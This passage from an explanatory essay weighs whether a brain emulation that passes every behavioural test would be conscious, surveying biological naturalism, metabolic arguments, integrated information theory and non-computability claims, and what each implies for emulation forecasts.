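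Robots are an intermediate case. Seth notes that a robot could have real needs, such as maintaining its energy and avoiding damage, although it wouldn't continually rebuild itself as an organism does. Organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory, are by contrast alive but typically have no body. If an organoid turned out to have experiences, life might matter for consciousness while a body didn't.

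Seth's own view is biological naturalism, the claim that only living things can be conscious, though not all of them need be. His positive argument goes roughly like this:

1. What we perceive is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals, which it corrects when its predictions turn out wrong.
2. The brain also makes predictions about the inside of the body, mainly to keep conditions there within safe limits. Emotions and moods come from this regulation.
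3. Regulation goes all the way down. Every cell, including every neuron, keeps regenerating its own parts and maintaining its own boundary, a process called autopoiesis.
4. According to a disputed theory known as the free energy principle, prediction in the brain and self-maintenance in cells are at bottom the same process.
5. So experience probably depends on living matter, which an ordinary computer isn't.

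Seth says that this case isn't conclusive and may be entirely wrong. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* collects several published replies. Leonard Dung points out that the argument needs a feature that consciousness requires and only living things can have, and he thinks Seth hasn't shown that consciousness requires any of the features Seth proposes. Matthias Michel adds that sponges, bacteria and yeast also minimise free energy, and that people keep breathing under general anaesthesia. Seth can answer that he considers life necessary for consciousness, not sufficient, so unconscious living things aren't counterexamples. But Michel's examples still leave us without evidence that these processes are specifically linked to consciousness.

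Kleiner doubts that these features are unique to life. Engineers already build machines that use predictive processing, continuous signals and robotic bodies. A biological naturalist who relies on such features may have to call some machines conscious, or keep switching to features that machines don't yet have.

Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes biological naturalism but rejects the part about prediction, arguing that the purpose of action isn't to make sensations predictable. A male funnel-web spider would meet few surprises if he stayed in his den, but he would never mate. A coral releases its eggs and sperm into the sea and gets no feedback on whether the timing was right.

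### Metabolism and behaviour

Godfrey-Smith has also argued that a silicon part could never do exactly what a neuron does, because metabolism, electric fields and fine timing influence how neurons behave. The philosopher Rosa Cao similarly argues that evolution built mental functions on top of whatever chemistry was already there, so the two are hard to separate. Seth reviews both arguments and adds evidence that some spikes protect neurons from a build-up of damaging chemicals. Firing may therefore help maintain a neuron as well as send a signal.

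If they are right, step 2 of the replacement argument fails. Chalmers replies that his principle would still be true, since it covers only systems that have the same organisation. But the principle then doesn't cover an emulation whose neurons behave differently from real ones.

One of Cao's examples is nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes. Silicon neurons would have to detect it in far more places than is practical. This is a serious problem for a chip implanted in a living brain, but a smaller one for an emulation, which simulates the nitric oxide as well as the neurons.

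By a rough calculation, the added computation could be small. Dividing a human brain's 1.2 million cubic millimetres into cubes 10 micrometres wide gives 1.2 × 10¹² cubes. Updating the concentration in each cube 1,000 times a second, at ten operations per update, takes 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That is 2% of what the five-compartment brain model with learning already needs. The protective spikes might require only a few extra variables per neuron.

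These are the favourable cases. If behaviour instead depends on small molecules throughout every neuron, the emulation has to run at the roadmap's level 6, and one brain would need thousands of times the world's supply of AI chips. The argument from metabolism is therefore about how much detail an emulation needs, and experiments on scale separation could settle it.

Seth also argues from energy use. For a program to run identically on any machine, the hardware has to keep correcting errors, which uses power. Brains use so little power that their computations, if they perform any, are probably "mortal", meaning inseparable from the particular hardware they run on. A digital emulation could still imitate such a brain, but modellers would have to measure the quirks of its individual neurons instead of assuming standard ones. Seth leaves open whether such an imitation would be enough to produce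 consciousness.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory, which holds that experience depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. A system has more experience the more its parts together constrain its past and future states, beyond what they would if it were split into independent pieces. Under this theory, a network made of either cells or silicon has some experience if it has the right kind of loops, and none if signals only travel forwards.

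According to the theory, experience depends on a machine's physical wiring, not on its program. The theory's supporters calculate that ordinary computer hardware divides into many small units, each with very little integration. If they are right, Anna's emulation would have little or no experience on a cluster of graphics processors, even if it copied her brain perfectly. It might have a great deal of experience on a machine with a separate circuit for every neuron, connected like the neurons in her brain.

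The theory is therefore compatible with replacing neurons with chips one at a time, as long as the chips affect one another as the neurons did. The theory and Chalmers's view differ when one component takes over the work of many. Most proposed emulations depend on that step, so this difference matters more for them than the familiar disagreement over whether a mind can run on silicon instead of carbon.

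The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that, by the theory's measure, a large enough grid of simple logic gates would be more conscious than a person, even if it did nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. People who find this absurd have good reason to doubt what the theory implies about emulations too.

### Whether the brain is computable

The physicist Roger Penrose and the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis both deny that an ordinary computer could reproduce what a brain does. If either is right, Anna's emulation could never have passed the tests. Penrose's argument, from *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), uses a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel:

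1. Suppose some program captures all the mathematical reasoning that a human mathematician can do.
2. By Gödel's theorem, if the program is consistent, there is a true statement about numbers that it can't prove.
3. The mathematician can see that this statement is true.
4. So the program doesn't capture the mathematician's reasoning after all.

The usual reply is that step 3 is false. The mathematician can see that the statement is true only by knowing that the program is consistent, and nobody could check that for a program as complicated as a brain. The mathematician can prove only that *if* the program is consistent, then the statement is true, and the program can prove that too.

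Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff later proposed that consciousness depends on quantum events in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Critics doubt that delicate quantum states could last long enough in a warm, wet brain. Seth adds that even if quantum effects play a part in human consciousness, they might not be necessary for consciousness in general.

A system can be unpredictable and still be computable. Computers routinely simulate realistic weather, for example, even though weather is unpredictable beyond a couple of weeks. Nicolelis argues that no computer can reproduce the brain, because its activity arises from unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells. But that unpredictability doesn't rule out emulation, because an emulation doesn't have to predict exactly what the original person would have done.

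A better version of the objection is that brains use continuous quantities, which digital computers can only approximate. But a 32-bit number can represent a neuron's voltage to within about ten billionths of a volt, an error far smaller than the random fluctuations in a living cell. The objection would defeat emulation only if some brain process depended on differences smaller than the brain's own noise, and nobody has found one.

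Sandberg and Bostrom base their case on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that an idealised computer called a Turing machine can compute anything that a physical system can compute. They add that the computation might be impractically large even if the thesis is true. This is a much more likely obstacle than Gödel's theorem.

### Which arguments would change a forecast

The table applies each view to Anna's emulation.

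| View | What it implies about an emulation that passes every test | Effect on forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism (Chalmers) | It has the same experiences as Anna, if it copies her organisation finely enough | None |
| Searle | Passing the tests is no reason to think it has experiences | None |
| Embodiment, simulated body allowed | It can have experiences if brain and body are properly connected | Slightly later |
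| Embodiment, living body required | It has no experiences | None |
| Biological naturalism (Seth) | It probably has no experiences | None, unless some abilities also require life |
| Integrated information theory | It has little or no experience on ordinary chips | None |
| Metabolism (Cao, Godfrey-Smith) | It must include more chemistry than most models do, or the chemistry didn't matter | Possibly much later |
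| Non-computability (Penrose, Nicolelis) | It can't exist on an ordinary computer | Never |

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, divides biological naturalists into two groups. The first thinks computers will lack some ability that consciousness requires. The second thinks computers could have every such ability and still lack experience. A forecaster needs to consider only the first view. Its defenders have to name the ability and show that computers can't realistically acquire it. Schwitzgebel thinks this will be hard, since most of the leading scientific candidates, such as monitoring one's own mental states, look like things a computer could do.

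Different objections apply to the view that an emulation without a living body would lack only experience. Behaviourally sophisticated aliens may well have evolved elsewhere with quite different chemistry, and it would be odd if only creatures built like us were conscious. Consciousness would also seem to have no psychological function if two beings could plan, learn and talk about themselves equally well and only one of them felt anything. Schwitzgebel doesn't rule the view out, but he thinks anyone who holds it needs to argue for it.

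If Anna's emulation passed every test on an ordinary computer, Penrose and Nicolelis would be wrong. Searle and Tononi would have no reason to change their minds, because they never denied that a computer could behave like a person. The emulation could not settle the matter by insisting that it was conscious, either. Chalmers expects that someone with silicon circuits in their head would report no change, and his opponents can expect the same.

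Evidence about experience would probably have to come from living brains. *If machines cannot be conscious, how would we know?* calls on biological naturalists to make testable predictions. Suppose researchers found a metabolic process in neurons that stopped whenever people lost consciousness, even when the neurons' electrical activity stayed the same. That would be a good reason to doubt that Anna's emulation felt anything, however well it behaved.
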